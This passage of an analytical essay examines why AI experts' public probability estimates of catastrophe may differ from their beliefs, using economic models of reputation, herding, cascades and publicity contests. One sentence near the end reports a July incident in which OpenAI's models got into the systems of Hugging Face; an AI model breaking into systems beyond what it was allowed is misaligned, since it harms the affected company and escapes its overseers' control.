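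The table above shows why. All three experts received the same 50% signal, but the honest estimate is 1.6% for the one with the weakest information and 39% for the one with the strongest. Better informed experts move further from the common expectation, so an audience that knows this will treat an estimate far from that expectation as evidence of good information. The expert who believes 1.6% can therefore pass for a better informed one by saying 9%, and no outcome will ever reveal that she exaggerated.

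Both models assume that the audience never learns the truth, but they differ in whether the speaker knows the quality of her own information. If she doesn't, an extreme signal makes her look badly informed, because it is probably a mistake. If she does, an extreme number makes her look well informed. Marinovic and colleagues note that the two effects can coexist when outcomes are observable, and that which is stronger then depends on how firmly the public holds the common expectation, µ. The incentive to exaggerate is stronger when the public is very sure of µ, because departing from it is then an impressive claim to knowledge. If the public has little idea what to expect, departing from µ impresses nobody, and the pull towards the middle is stronger.

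Which assumption fits an AI expert depends on what "the quality of her information" means. An employee of an AI company who has read the test results of an unreleased model knows that she has seen something outsiders haven't, and outsiders know it too. In this sense insiders resemble Prendergast and Stole's manager. But p(doom) also depends on judgement about how far to extrapolate from such results to the end of civilisation, and people learn from feedback how good their judgement is. An economist who has forecast inflation for twenty years has had plenty of feedback, but an AI expert has had none on catastrophe, so she is closer to the forecaster who doesn't know her own precision.

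That doesn't quite settle the matter in favour of conservatism, because the exaggeration depends on what the speaker believes about her own information. Someone who is wrongly certain of her insight has the same motive to display it as someone who is rightly certain. The probability she sincerely holds will also be too far from the consensus, so only part of her error comes from exaggeration.

Both models also require a common expectation, which is hard to identify in the AI debate. The audience can infer a speaker's private information from an estimate only if it knows what the speaker believed beforehand. Marinovic and colleagues concede that economic forecasters may start from different beliefs or interpret the same news through different models, and they call extending their framework to cover this a research priority. The estimates of the concerned specialists and the sceptics whom Rosenberg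 and colleagues brought together differed by a factor of more than 150. A public estimate of 5% would look like a bold claim to private knowledge to the sceptics, but would seem timid to the specialists.

### Evidence from analysts and economists

Field researchers can't see a forecaster's private signal, so they compare forecasters who have more to lose with those who have less. Young analysts still have to earn a reputation, so the theory predicts that they will stay closer to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) and Clement and Tse (2005) found that they do, and Marinovic and colleagues regard the pattern as consistent with reputational motives. But beginners may also stay close to the consensus because they have worse information. Even an honest forecaster would do so if her own evidence deserved only a tenth of the weight.

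Older economic forecasters behave partly as the theory would suggest. Owen Lamont collected the growth forecasts that Business Week printed at the end of each year, and found in 2002 that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. If they had merely stopped shading their forecasts, they should have become more accurate, so they seem to have exaggerated instead. This fits Avery and Chevalier's (1999) suggestion that young people play safe because they know little about their own ability, while older people have grown confident of theirs and want to show it.

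Prendergast and Stole describe the reverse order. The manager in their model exaggerates at first and later becomes too conservative. He is unwilling to change his investments when new information arrives, because changing course would show that his earlier decision rested on poor information. Both patterns can be right, since Lamont's forecasters faced a new growth rate every year, whereas the manager makes repeated decisions about one unchanging project.

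A p(doom) is much more like the project, because an expert answers the same question in interview after interview. If she moves from 30% to 5%, she gives the audience a reason to doubt how well informed she was when she said 30%. So the economists' finding about age may not transfer. On Prendergast and Stole's account, a newcomer to the AI debate would start with a very high or very low number and then defend it for too long. Hinton's repeated estimate of 10 to 20% would fit the later stage of that pattern, but it would fit equally well if his opinion hasn't changed.

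Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) found the result that is hardest for reputational theories to explain. A forecaster can impress clients before the outcome is known by revising the way good forecasters do, so career concerns should push everyone's revisions towards the pattern typical of accurate forecasters. In Ehrbeck and Waldmann's data, forecasters who made larger changes had larger errors, so imitating the accurate ones would have meant revising modestly. But changes were also positively correlated with errors, as one would expect if forecasters were revising too far. Marinovic and colleagues accept that these findings cast doubt on the reputational explanation of forecast bias. Sincere overconfidence in new information would explain them without any strategic behaviour.

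The field studies are better evidence that young professionals stay closer to the consensus than of why they do. They also come from markets where outcomes are known within about a year, so they can't show how career concerns affect a forecast that nobody will check.

### A laboratory test with coloured balls

In a laboratory, researchers can give people private information and record exactly who misreports it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) had 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan play the roles of reporter and evaluator for 64 rounds. In each round, a ball came from one of two equally likely urns. Every ball had an outer shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The shell's colour always matched the core's in the informative urn, but revealed nothing about it in the uninformative urn.

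The reporter saw only the shell and reported a colour. The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter was paid that percentage of a euro, so being right could help reporters only by making them seem well informed. The only lie the rules allowed was to report blue after seeing orange.

In some blocks of rounds 8 balls in 10 had a blue core, and in others 6 in 10. The reporter's incentive to be honest depends on this difference. With 8 in 10, a ball with an orange shell still has a 57% chance of having a blue core, so a false report of blue is more likely to match the core than a true report of orange. With 6 in 10, a ball with an orange shell has an orange core two times in three, and a reporter whose evaluator trusts her does best by telling the truth.

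After some practice, reporters chose the honest plan 37% of the time in the 8-in-10 rounds and 49% of the time in the 6-in-10 rounds. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. The amount of lying in the 6-in-10 rounds is harder to explain. Given how the evaluators actually behaved, honesty earned slightly more than lying in those rounds (about 2.4 points on the evaluator's 100-point scale), yet reporters lied about half the time. In the 8-in-10 rounds, lying earned about 10 points more than honesty.

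The averages hide differences between reporters. About 41% mostly lied regardless of the urn, and 30% mostly told the truth even when it cost them money. Another 15% mostly told the truth in the 6-in-10 rounds and mostly lied in the 8-in-10 rounds. The theory allows for this last group and for the habitual liars, because even in the 6-in-10 rounds lying is the best reply to an evaluator who expects it. It doesn't allow for the 30% who stayed honest in the 8-in-10 rounds. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some people just dislike lying. That group is large enough to matter for any argument that infers that experts shade their forecasts from the fact that they have a reason to.

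Evaluators also made mistakes. In the 8-in-10 rounds, when a report of blue turned out wrong, an evaluator who knew how often reporters lied should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44%, but the average evaluator put it at 30%. Evaluators seem to have treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as lies, which made accuracy more valuable to reporters than it should have been.

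In another version of the experiment, 47 new reporters faced a computer that treated every report as honest. Honesty rose to about 66% in the 6-in-10 rounds but didn't change in the 8-in-10 rounds. Another 48 reporters faced a computer that learned from experience how far to trust them, and they behaved just as reporters had with human evaluators. Trust therefore made reporters more honest only when the common expectation was weak enough for honesty to benefit them, and an audience that had begun to doubt them didn't get more honest reports.

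Meloso and colleagues also predict that reporters would always say blue if evaluators never saw the core. In the 8-in-10 rounds, the informative urn holds eight blue shells and the uninformative one holds five, so an evaluator who trusts the report should put the chance of an informative urn at 62% after blue and 29% after orange. Blue still has the advantage in the 6-in-10 rounds, at 55% to 44%. This is the simplest form of the prediction that unchecked experts repeat the common view, but the experiment didn't include a version that would test it.

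If blue stands for "no catastrophe" and orange for a warning sign, most of the public probably leans toward blue at least as heavily as the 8-in-10 urn does. An expert with a faint warning sign would then do better to keep quiet about it. But reporters in the experiment never knew which urn their ball had come from. An expert who knew that hers came from the informative urn would want to say so, and a surprising report might be her only way to do it.

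The experiment's results also seem to conflict with some field studies. Reporters in the experiment became more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, but Olsen (1996) found more herding (moving a forecast towards the consensus further than the evidence warrants) in more uncertain conditions, and Krishnan, Lim and Zhou (2006) found more of it at longer horizons. This may be because the experiment weakened the common expectation without making private signals less informative. In markets, both are probably weaker for distant outcomes, and forecasters with poor signals will make similar forecasts whatever their motives. Both are also weak for questions about AI over the next century, so neither the experimental nor the field results apply directly.

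### Whose opinion an AI expert depends on

In the model, the forecaster moves her forecast towards the number expected by whoever controls her career. An economist at a bank knows roughly what that number is, because a survey publishes it. AI experts depend on several audiences with different expectations, so the same person could have a reason to raise her estimate for one audience and lower it for another.

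In an extension of the worked example, an expert believes the risk is 5%, the precisions are again equal, and her audience's expectation differs from her own starting point. Before the concerned specialists in Rosenberg's study, who averaged 20%, she looks best informed if she says about 10%. Before the sceptics, who averaged 0.12%, she looks best informed if she says about 0.8%. Career concerns alone would therefore make her public estimates differ by a factor of about thirteen, even though her belief is the same.

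Applying this to real institutions takes some guesswork about what they expect and how much, if at all, they judge people by their p(doom). University departments appoint and promote people largely on published work, which other academics can examine directly, so a computer scientist with a strong technical record has little to fear from an eccentric p(doom). A young researcher who studies AI risk is more exposed, because much of her work also concerns an outcome her colleagues can't observe. If those colleagues think extinction is far-fetched, she has a reason to understate her p(doom).

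AI laboratories can also judge most of their staff on things that resolve quickly, such as whether a model works. On catastrophe, though, they have people who have seen the same confidential results and have probably drifted towards their own shared expectation. Jacob Coxon alleges that senior people at Anthropic admit to more fear in private than to the press. Career concerns would produce this gap if colleagues expect a higher number than journalists do. The private number may not be honest either, because a researcher who wants colleagues to think her perceptive has a reason to shade towards their expectation. The probability she actually believes could lie between what she tells colleagues and what she tells a reporter. Pressure from an employer with money at stake would produce a similar gap.

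Organisations that work on AI safety exist because their founders thought the danger was serious. A job candidate who gives an estimate of 0.1% may seem not to have understood the arguments, so most applicants have a reason to raise their estimates. Someone who believes 99%, however, would have a reason to move down towards colleagues who say 20%. These organisations should also be the hardest to impress by repeating their own number, since their staff know the standard arguments well enough to notice when a candidate is reciting them.

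The officials and ministers who appoint government advisers may have expectations closer to the public's than to the specialists'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought even a smaller AI disaster much less likely than the median expert did. An adviser who wants to seem sound would then give a lower estimate than she believes. But officials usually know they lack the expert's information, and they may hire her for that reason. In that case, an estimate that merely matches their own gives them no reason to prefer her to anyone else.

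Senior people should feel all these pressures less. Marinovic and colleagues expect forecasts to become more varied as forecasters age and care less about reputation, and Stickel (1990) and Graham (1999) found that good past performance makes people less likely to herd. AI experts can't build a track record of predicting catastrophe, so any such freedom has to come from other achievements. Hinton and LeCun both have these, and they disagree sharply. One would expect this of experts whom nobody can promote or dismiss, but journalists also seek out famous people who disagree sharply.

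A post on X reaches all of these audiences at once, so Hubinger could not give his colleagues 10% and ministers a lower number. His readers knew that he worked inside a leading laboratory, so a high number could display inside knowledge, as in Prendergast and Stole's model. If he instead lowered his number towards what the public expected, he believed the probability was higher than 10%. The number alone is consistent with either explanation, and also with him reporting what he believed.

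## Herding: moving towards what colleagues say

The day after Hubinger's post, a presenter on the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he also saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate this, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", so viewers had now heard roughly the same number from two experts.

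Hinton may have reached that number from his own evidence, treated Hubinger's view as evidence, or found it easier to agree with a figure that a colleague had already defended. Only the last would be strategic bias, but he would have given the same answer on television in all three cases.

### How honest people come to ignore their own evidence

Suppose a panel of experts must say in public, one after another, whether a new AI system is dangerous or safe. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and each expert has private evidence that points to the truth two times in three.

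Anna's evidence points to danger, and she says so. Ben's evidence also points to danger. On his own he would put the chance of danger at 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, but Anna's statement doubles the odds to 4 to 1, so he raises his estimate to 80%. Learning from a colleague in this way generally improves forecasts. Three experts who pooled their evidence and went with the majority would be right 74% of the time.

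Carla's evidence points to safety. She weighs it against what Anna and Ben must have seen, gets odds of 2 to 1 for danger, and says "dangerous". She would have said the same if her own evidence had pointed to danger, so the next speaker, Omar, learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he and everyone after him also say "dangerous", whatever their own evidence shows.

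Economists call this an *informational cascade*. Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. A hundred experts can agree based on what only two of them saw. There is a one in nine chance that Anna and Ben are both wrong, and a four in nine chance that both are right. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next speaker starts from scratch, so the panel settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many experts it has. If 99 experts wrote down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

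Nobody in the cascade is dishonest. Carla believes that the system is probably dangerous, so her held and stated views are the same. The audience is still worse off, because it never finds out what she saw.

The cascade also depends on the experts giving a one-word verdict. If Carla had stated a probability, she would have said 67%, or 89% if her evidence had pointed to danger. Omar could have worked out her evidence from her number. So cascades can start when experts answer yes or no, or sign a letter, but not when they state exact and honest probabilities.

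### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) proposed a reason for copying that does involve strategic bias. In their model, as Marinovic and colleagues describe it, two managers make investment decisions one after the other, and each cares only about appearing well informed to a superior. If well-informed managers tend to see the same evidence, the second manager ignores his own information and copies the first. He is following one particular colleague who has already decided, whereas the lone forecaster in the previous section shaded his forecast towards what the public expected.

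An example with invented numbers shows why Ben copies Anna. Suppose half of all experts are good and half are poor. Good experts all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while a poor expert's evidence is no better than a coin toss. Anna has said "dangerous", and an employer who takes statements at face value is judging Ben.

| What the employer learns about Ben | Chance the employer gives that Ben is good |
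|---|---|
| He agreed with Anna and both were right | 65% |
| He disagreed with Anna and was right | 53% |
| He agreed with Anna and both were wrong | 46% |
| He disagreed with Anna and was wrong | 13% |
| He agreed with Anna and nobody learns the truth | 60% |
| He disagreed with Anna and nobody learns the truth | 33% |

Ben's reputation suffers far more if he is wrong alone than if he and Anna are both wrong, because two good experts would have made the same mistake. Suppose his evidence points to safety. It cancels out Anna's, so he thinks danger and safety are equally likely. He can then expect the employer to put the chance that he is a good expert at 56% if he agrees with her, and at 33% if he reports what he saw.

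The last two rows matter most for AI. If nobody ever learns the truth, agreeing is worth 27 percentage points to Ben instead of 22. Reputational herding can therefore survive on a question that never resolves. What it needs is an audience that believes good experts agree with one another. (Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed that copying can arise without this assumption, by a route similar to the cascade.)

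The general public has little reason to think that an expert who disagrees with Hinton is ignorant. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and LeCun dismisses a danger that the other two warn about.

The belief is more plausible inside a smaller circle. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, said in 2023 that he put the probability of doom at 70%, and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the remark. Kokotajlo may well be giving his honest opinion of the arguments, but a junior researcher in his circle who believes 5% knows that at least one senior colleague would consider that estimate very unreasonable.

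### Why a narrow spread doesn't prove herding

Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters with poor information would produce closely bunched forecasts with large errors, even without herding. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) had taken this pattern among financial analysts as a strong sign of herding.

Suppose growth typically differs from the common expectation by two percentage points. One group of forecasters has poor private evidence, with a typical error of six points. Honest members of this group give their own evidence 10% of the weight, so their forecasts spread around the group's average by about 0.6 points. A second group has better evidence, with a typical error of two points, and should give it 50% of the weight, which would produce a spread of one point. If its members herd and give their evidence only 30%, their spread is also 0.6 points, and an observer who sees only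 the forecasts can't tell the two groups apart.

Evidence about AI catastrophe is probably poor, so honest experts who started from the same place would bunch together anyway.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) tested for herding by comparing analysts' forecasts with the profits companies went on to report. If an analyst publishes what she believes, her forecast should be too high about as often as it is too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's profit is 10 and an analyst believes it will be 12. If she herds and publishes 11, the actual profit will be above her forecast more than half the time, and if she exaggerates and publishes 13, it will be below her forecast more than half the time. Over thousands of forecasts, the pattern shows whether analysts tend to herd or exaggerate.

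The analysts they studied had moved away from the consensus. Chen and Jiang (2005) used a related test and also found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information. But the evidence on recommendations to buy or sell shares suggests that analysts herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations further from the consensus, as they would if investors expected analysts to herd and took a departure from the consensus as a sign that the analyst had strong evidence.

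Nobody can run Bernhardt and colleagues' test on p(doom), because it requires known outcomes. Waiting wouldn't help much, since if humanity is still here in 2036, every probability above zero for the decade will have been higher than the outcome, whether or not the expert who gave it was following colleagues. The claim that AI experts herd therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, and the best data from finance give no reason to assume they do.

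### Which consensus?

A company analyst can look up the average forecast of the other analysts, but an AI expert has several groups of colleagues whose typical estimates differ widely.

Academics in machine learning are one such group. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, specialists in AI risk averaged 20%, while the group made up mainly of superforecasters averaged 0.12%.

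Laboratory staff may not share a consensus. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well. This is one person's account, and he had just resigned in protest. If he is right, a researcher who moved from one company to the other would find that their new colleagues considered a different estimate of the risk of catastrophe normal.

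Suppose each expert moves halfway, in log-odds, towards the average of their own group.

| Group | Held probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 50% | 33% |
| Concerned | 20% | 20% |
| Concerned | 5% | 10% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 1% |
| Sceptical | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Herding shrinks the spread within each group but leaves the gap between the groups' averages unchanged. It most distorts the views of experts in the middle. One who believes 5% and another who believes 2% nearly agree, but they state 10% and 1%, so their estimates differ by a factor of ten instead of two and a half.

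Herding of this kind would make the debate look more polarised than it is. But readers can't infer herding from the polarisation, since separate clusters would also form if people had different evidence or chose their colleagues because they already agreed with them.

### Hinton's two numbers

The clearest account of an expert adjusting for colleagues comes from Hinton, who told METR that he gives 10 to 20%, not his own figure of above 50%, because other people think the risk is lower. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and his adjusted one is 15%. If he gives himself and his colleagues equal weight in log-odds, their typical estimate would have to be about 3% to justify the adjustment. If he gives his own view only a tenth of the weight, their estimate would have to be about 13%. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5%, which would imply that Hinton gives his own estimate about 40%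 of the weight. None of these weights is unreasonable for a Nobel laureate who respects his colleagues.

Hinton's words about the higher figure, "I don't say that", could also mean that he gives a lower one to look sensible, and some later remarks fit that reading. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he more recently told journalists there are deniers at zero, prophets of doom at 99%, and reasonable people like himself. According to the article, his number is meant to show that the danger is serious and that humanity will probably be fine if it does the right thing. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the positions of both LeCun and Yudkowsky extreme. But he might say the same things if he simply thought both men were wrong.

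Sincere updating still seems the better explanation. Someone who lowered his number to protect his reputation would be unlikely to announce the higher one in a recorded session. Hinton also seems willing to offend people with low estimates. In the Newsnight interview, he said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

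Even though Hinton is honest about this, his 10 to 20% already contains his colleagues' opinions, so anyone who averages it with their own estimates counts those opinions twice. His figure above 50% is more useful for an average because it adds information that the other estimates don't contain. If Anyone Builds It quotes that figure but leaves out the range Hinton prefers. Its authors campaign against building superintelligence, and their page would give readers a much more pessimistic impression of Hinton's view than the newspapers would.

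### Round numbers

Public estimates cluster at a few values, such as 5%, 10% and 20%. The page from If Anyone Builds It lists three experts who gave 20% in 2023, each for a different event. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind estimated the chance that she would die from AI before 2100, and said the number was off the top of her head. Christiano estimated the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and Bengio the chance that things would turn out "catastrophic". Careful calculations would be unlikely to give the same answer for three different events.

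Copying and rounding would each produce a cluster of estimates at 10%. Someone whose belief lies between 15% and 25% will probably say 20% without considering colleagues' estimates. But if a famous researcher announced 7% and others then began to say 7%, rounding couldn't explain it, although they might have honestly learned from the researcher's estimate instead of copying it.

Sometimes an estimate is visibly borrowed. An interviewer said his own guess was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Lists of expert opinion now give 10 to 90% as Leike's estimate. The interviewer supplied those numbers, although Leike may already have held exactly that view.

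Experts' estimates may also influence the public's. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, tested how people respond to various arguments about AI risk. One argument was that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction. A commenter on the results guessed that participants' estimates had fallen after they read this argument because people moved towards the 5%. Even if that guess is right, a member of the public who started at 11% and then heard that experts say 5% would have had good reason to lower their estimate.

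### Signatures and endorsements

In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it without contradicting themselves. Krakovna, whose estimate was 20%, signed it, and so did Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose estimate was above 80%.

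A signature is public and offers only two options, so it meets a condition for a cascade that an exact probability does not. An unsure researcher who saw Hinton's and Bengio's names could reasonably conclude that they knew something she didn't, and sign against her own judgement. The next person would then see three names. Reputational herding would also apply, because being wrong is less embarrassing alongside two Turing Award winners.

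But a list of names doesn't show who had seen whose name before signing. If the organisers collected the best-known names privately and published them together, most of those people weren't responding to earlier signatures. The 2022 survey is also evidence against a cascade. Before the statement existed, nearly half of the respondents gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. People who believed that didn't need Hinton's encouragement to sign such a mild statement.

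Joining colleagues can also make people more honest. A researcher who privately put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, but kept quiet because the public thought the idea absurd, ran much less risk by signing as one of hundreds than by speaking alone. In that case, the early signatures would have brought what she said into line with what she believed.

The order of endorsements is clearer among the heads of AI companies. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed. Altman may have taken Amodei's alarm as evidence, or he may not have wanted to be the only chief executive who seemed careless.

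Two explanations involve no herding. First, all three men had seen the same recent incidents, including the July attack in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so they could have reached the same view separately. Second, each company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too, so an executive who had privately favoured a slowdown for years would have had good reason to wait for a competitor to go first. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, didn't join them, and put the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at 0%.

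### Counting the same evidence twice

Repetition can mislead readers even if every expert is sincere. After the Newsnight interview, International Business Times listed Hinton's 10% in an article on five experts who had warned about superintelligence. The number came from Hubinger, and Hinton agreed with it when the presenter put it to him. His agreement is some evidence, since he could have rejected the number. But it is much weaker evidence than an estimate he had made without hearing Hubinger's would have been, particularly since he said nobody knows how to make such an estimate.

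A reader who starts with a 1% estimate of AI catastrophe and treats each expert's alarm as independent evidence that triples the odds will reach about 3% after one report, 8% after two, and 21% after three. If all three reports are based on one person's estimate, she should have stopped at 3%.

Agreement between famous people has the same weakness. TechSpot reports that Hinton said he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" on an estimate of 10 to 20%. Their agreement would be informative if they had reached that range separately, but Hinton's estimate is a blend of what the people around him think.

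Averaging experts' estimates can also give a number that is too low. Marinovic and colleagues show that an average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to what the forecasters all knew at the start, because each forecast already includes it. Take the earlier example of an expert whose audience expects 1%, whose own evidence suggests 50%, and who honestly believes 9%. Suppose twenty such experts all started from 1% and each found separate evidence that suggests 50%. Their average is still 9%. Someone who could see all twenty pieces of evidence would count the starting point once instead of twenty times, and would arrive at about 45%.

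So twenty experts each publishing 9% could justify a much higher estimate if their evidence is separate, or no change if nineteen of them are repeating the twentieth. Readers could tell which only if the experts wrote down their own impressions before hearing anyone else's and said what evidence they were using, but experts rarely do either in public. Hinton partly did the first when he told METR about his own figure, above 50%, and he has since gone back to giving journalists the blended one.

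## Publicity: rewards for standing out

A forecaster who copies her colleagues avoids being wrong alone, but nobody will notice her for being right either. Some employers want her to be noticed, because frequent newspaper mentions attract clients. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models how forecasters behave when part of their pay depends on publicity.

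### Pay for being right alone

At the end of each year, Business Week printed economists' forecasts for the next one, with an article about the economist who had come closest the year before. The publisher of Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly newsletter that collects forecasts, honoured its best forecaster at an annual dinner. When Laurence Meyer was nominated to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice produced the newsletter's best forecast. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the worst forecaster, because firms contributed to these surveys for free and could stop. An unusual forecast could therefore win a prize and was unlikely to bring bad press.

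In the model, each of N firms employs one forecaster to predict a number such as next year's growth rate. All the forecasters agree on how likely each growth rate is, and they know what the others are publishing. A forecaster who publishes x can expect to be paid

w* − s(µ − x)² + bPf(x)/n(x)

Here µ is the average of the possible growth rates, weighted by their probabilities, and w* is her expected pay, before any bonus, if she publishes µ. The middle term is the penalty for inaccuracy, which grows with the square of the distance between x and µ. The weight s (not a stated probability here) measures how closely her employer ties her pay to accuracy.

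The last term is the publicity bonus. P is the value of the publicity for getting the growth rate exactly right, b is how much that publicity counts in the forecaster's pay, and f(x) is the probability that growth turns out to be x. The bonus is divided by n(x), the number of forecasters who publish x, because everyone who is right shares the publicity.

If forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy (b = 0), they all publish µ. If they are rewarded only for publicity (s = 0), each looks for the growth rate whose probability, divided by the number of people already forecasting it, is highest. Suppose 100 forecasters all hold the beliefs in the second column below.

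| Growth rate | Probability that everyone assigns | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | Forecasters if both pay | Forecasters if only publicity pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| 3% | 40% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 6 | 10 |

If all 100 forecasters publish 3%, each has a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the publicity, for an expected bonus of 0.004P (taking b as 1). A forecaster who switches to 5% has only a 10% chance of being right, but she would then get all the publicity, so her expected bonus is 0.1P, or 25 times as much. Others will follow her until every growth rate offers the same expected bonus, 0.01P. At that point 10 forecasters publish 5%, 40 publish 3%, and nobody gains by switching. The number of forecasters publishing each growth rate is then exactly proportional to its probability, or n(x)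 = Nf(x).

The fourth column assumes that a forecaster loses the equivalent of about a quarter of the average publicity bonus for a forecast one point away from 3%. The forecasts still spread out, but less.

The forecasters in the last column all hold the same beliefs, but an outsider reading their forecasts would think they disagree. Ten of them publish 5% although they think 3% is four times as likely. The average forecast is still 3%, because when many forecasters choose high numbers, low ones become more profitable. Laster and colleagues therefore expect the consensus to be nearly unbiased even when many individual forecasts are biased.

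### Who strays from the consensus

Under the model, forecasters whose employers care most about publicity should publish the numbers furthest from the consensus. Researchers can test this without knowing what the forecasters really believe. A manufacturer that uses forecasts to plan production should care mostly about accuracy, while an independent consultant, whose business depends on being known, should care more about attention.

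Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave to Blue Chip between 1976 and 1995. On average, independent forecasters were 0.82 percentage points from the consensus, and industrial corporations were 0.37 points from it. Banks were also close to the consensus, and securities firms fell between banks and independent forecasters. The type of firm explained about 10% of the variation in these distances.

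It explained less than 1% of the variation in direction. Independent forecasters were not consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than others, which is what one would expect if they wanted attention and had no stake in whether the number was high or low.

Straying from the consensus made forecasts less accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986, but none did so again between 1987 and 1995. Any firm that wanted only accuracy could have copied the published consensus, so the firms that strayed either wanted something else or thought their own forecasts were more accurate.

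The data can't show which explanation is right. Most of the variation is unrelated to the type of firm, and independent forecasters may differ from bank economists in other ways. They may have had worse information, or people who are unusually sure of their own judgement may be more likely to leave a bank and set up alone. Laster and colleagues call their own evidence for strategic behaviour "necessarily indirect".

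### Exaggeration or overconfidence

The handbook chapter by Marinovic and colleagues adds private information to the contest. A forecaster is most likely to be exactly right if she publishes her honest estimate, but a small move away from it barely lowers that probability. Fewer rivals make forecasts far from what everyone expected, so moving slightly further from the expected value noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share the prize with. She therefore goes past her honest estimate in the direction of her own evidence, which is the opposite of what a forecaster protecting a reputation does.

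Marinovic and colleagues estimated whether reputation or the contest influenced forecasters more, using 1,318 growth forecasts that Business Week printed for the years 1972 to 2004. An honest forecaster should have given her private information a weight of about 0.13, but the forecasters gave it about 0.27. If everyone expected growth of 3% and one forecaster's own evidence pointed to 7%, her honest estimate would have been about 3.5%, but she would have published about 4.1%. The estimated role of reputation was so small that they could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters cared only about the contest.

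That result depends on the strong assumptions that growth in each year is an independent draw, which they admit is unrealistic, and that all forecasters start from the same beliefs. If their starting beliefs differ, some of what looks like exaggeration is ordinary disagreement, and 0.27 is too high.

*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) reached a similar conclusion using a quarterly survey of about 40 forecasters run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A forecaster who wants to stand out would give too little weight to information that everyone has, such as the average from the previous survey, and too much weight to her own. The forecasters in the survey did both. After correcting for this, Gemmi and Valchev estimated that the forecasters truly disagreed 20 to 80% less than their published forecasts suggest.

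The Philadelphia survey is anonymous, but its respondents probably submit the same forecasts they make public, so the rewards of publicity could still affect their answers. When the European Central Bank asked the members of its own, similar panel in 2013, more than 80% said they submit the latest forecast they have.

A simpler explanation is that forecasters are overconfident. Forecasters who overrate their own models will give them too much weight and everyone else's information too little, and will publish exactly what they believe. Marinovic and colleagues say that their evidence fits this explanation too. Gemmi and Valchev argue against a different psychological theory, in which people overreact to all news alike. Their finding that forecasters underreact to public news is evidence against that theory, but not against overconfidence in one's own information.

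Their best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which the public sees only after five years. Except for government spending, those forecasts mostly show neither pattern. If overconfidence alone caused the patterns, the Fed's forecasts should show them too. However, the Fed's staff produce a single forecast together, and debating it may remove individual overconfidence as effectively as secrecy removes the wish for attention.

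### A contest that nobody can win

The contest rewards a forecaster only if events prove her right. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to publicize a correct forecast, so the prize, P, is zero for that outcome. The only remaining prize is for predicting survival, and most of the world would share it.

This kind of contest also suits probabilities badly, because extinction either happens or doesn't, whereas growth can come in at exactly the 3% someone forecast. If a newspaper gave a prize in 2030 for the closest estimate, Jensen Huang would win with his 0%, beating someone who had said 1% on excellent evidence. The contest therefore still rewards lower estimates, as scoring only the survivors did, but the incentive is weak because anyone can say zero.

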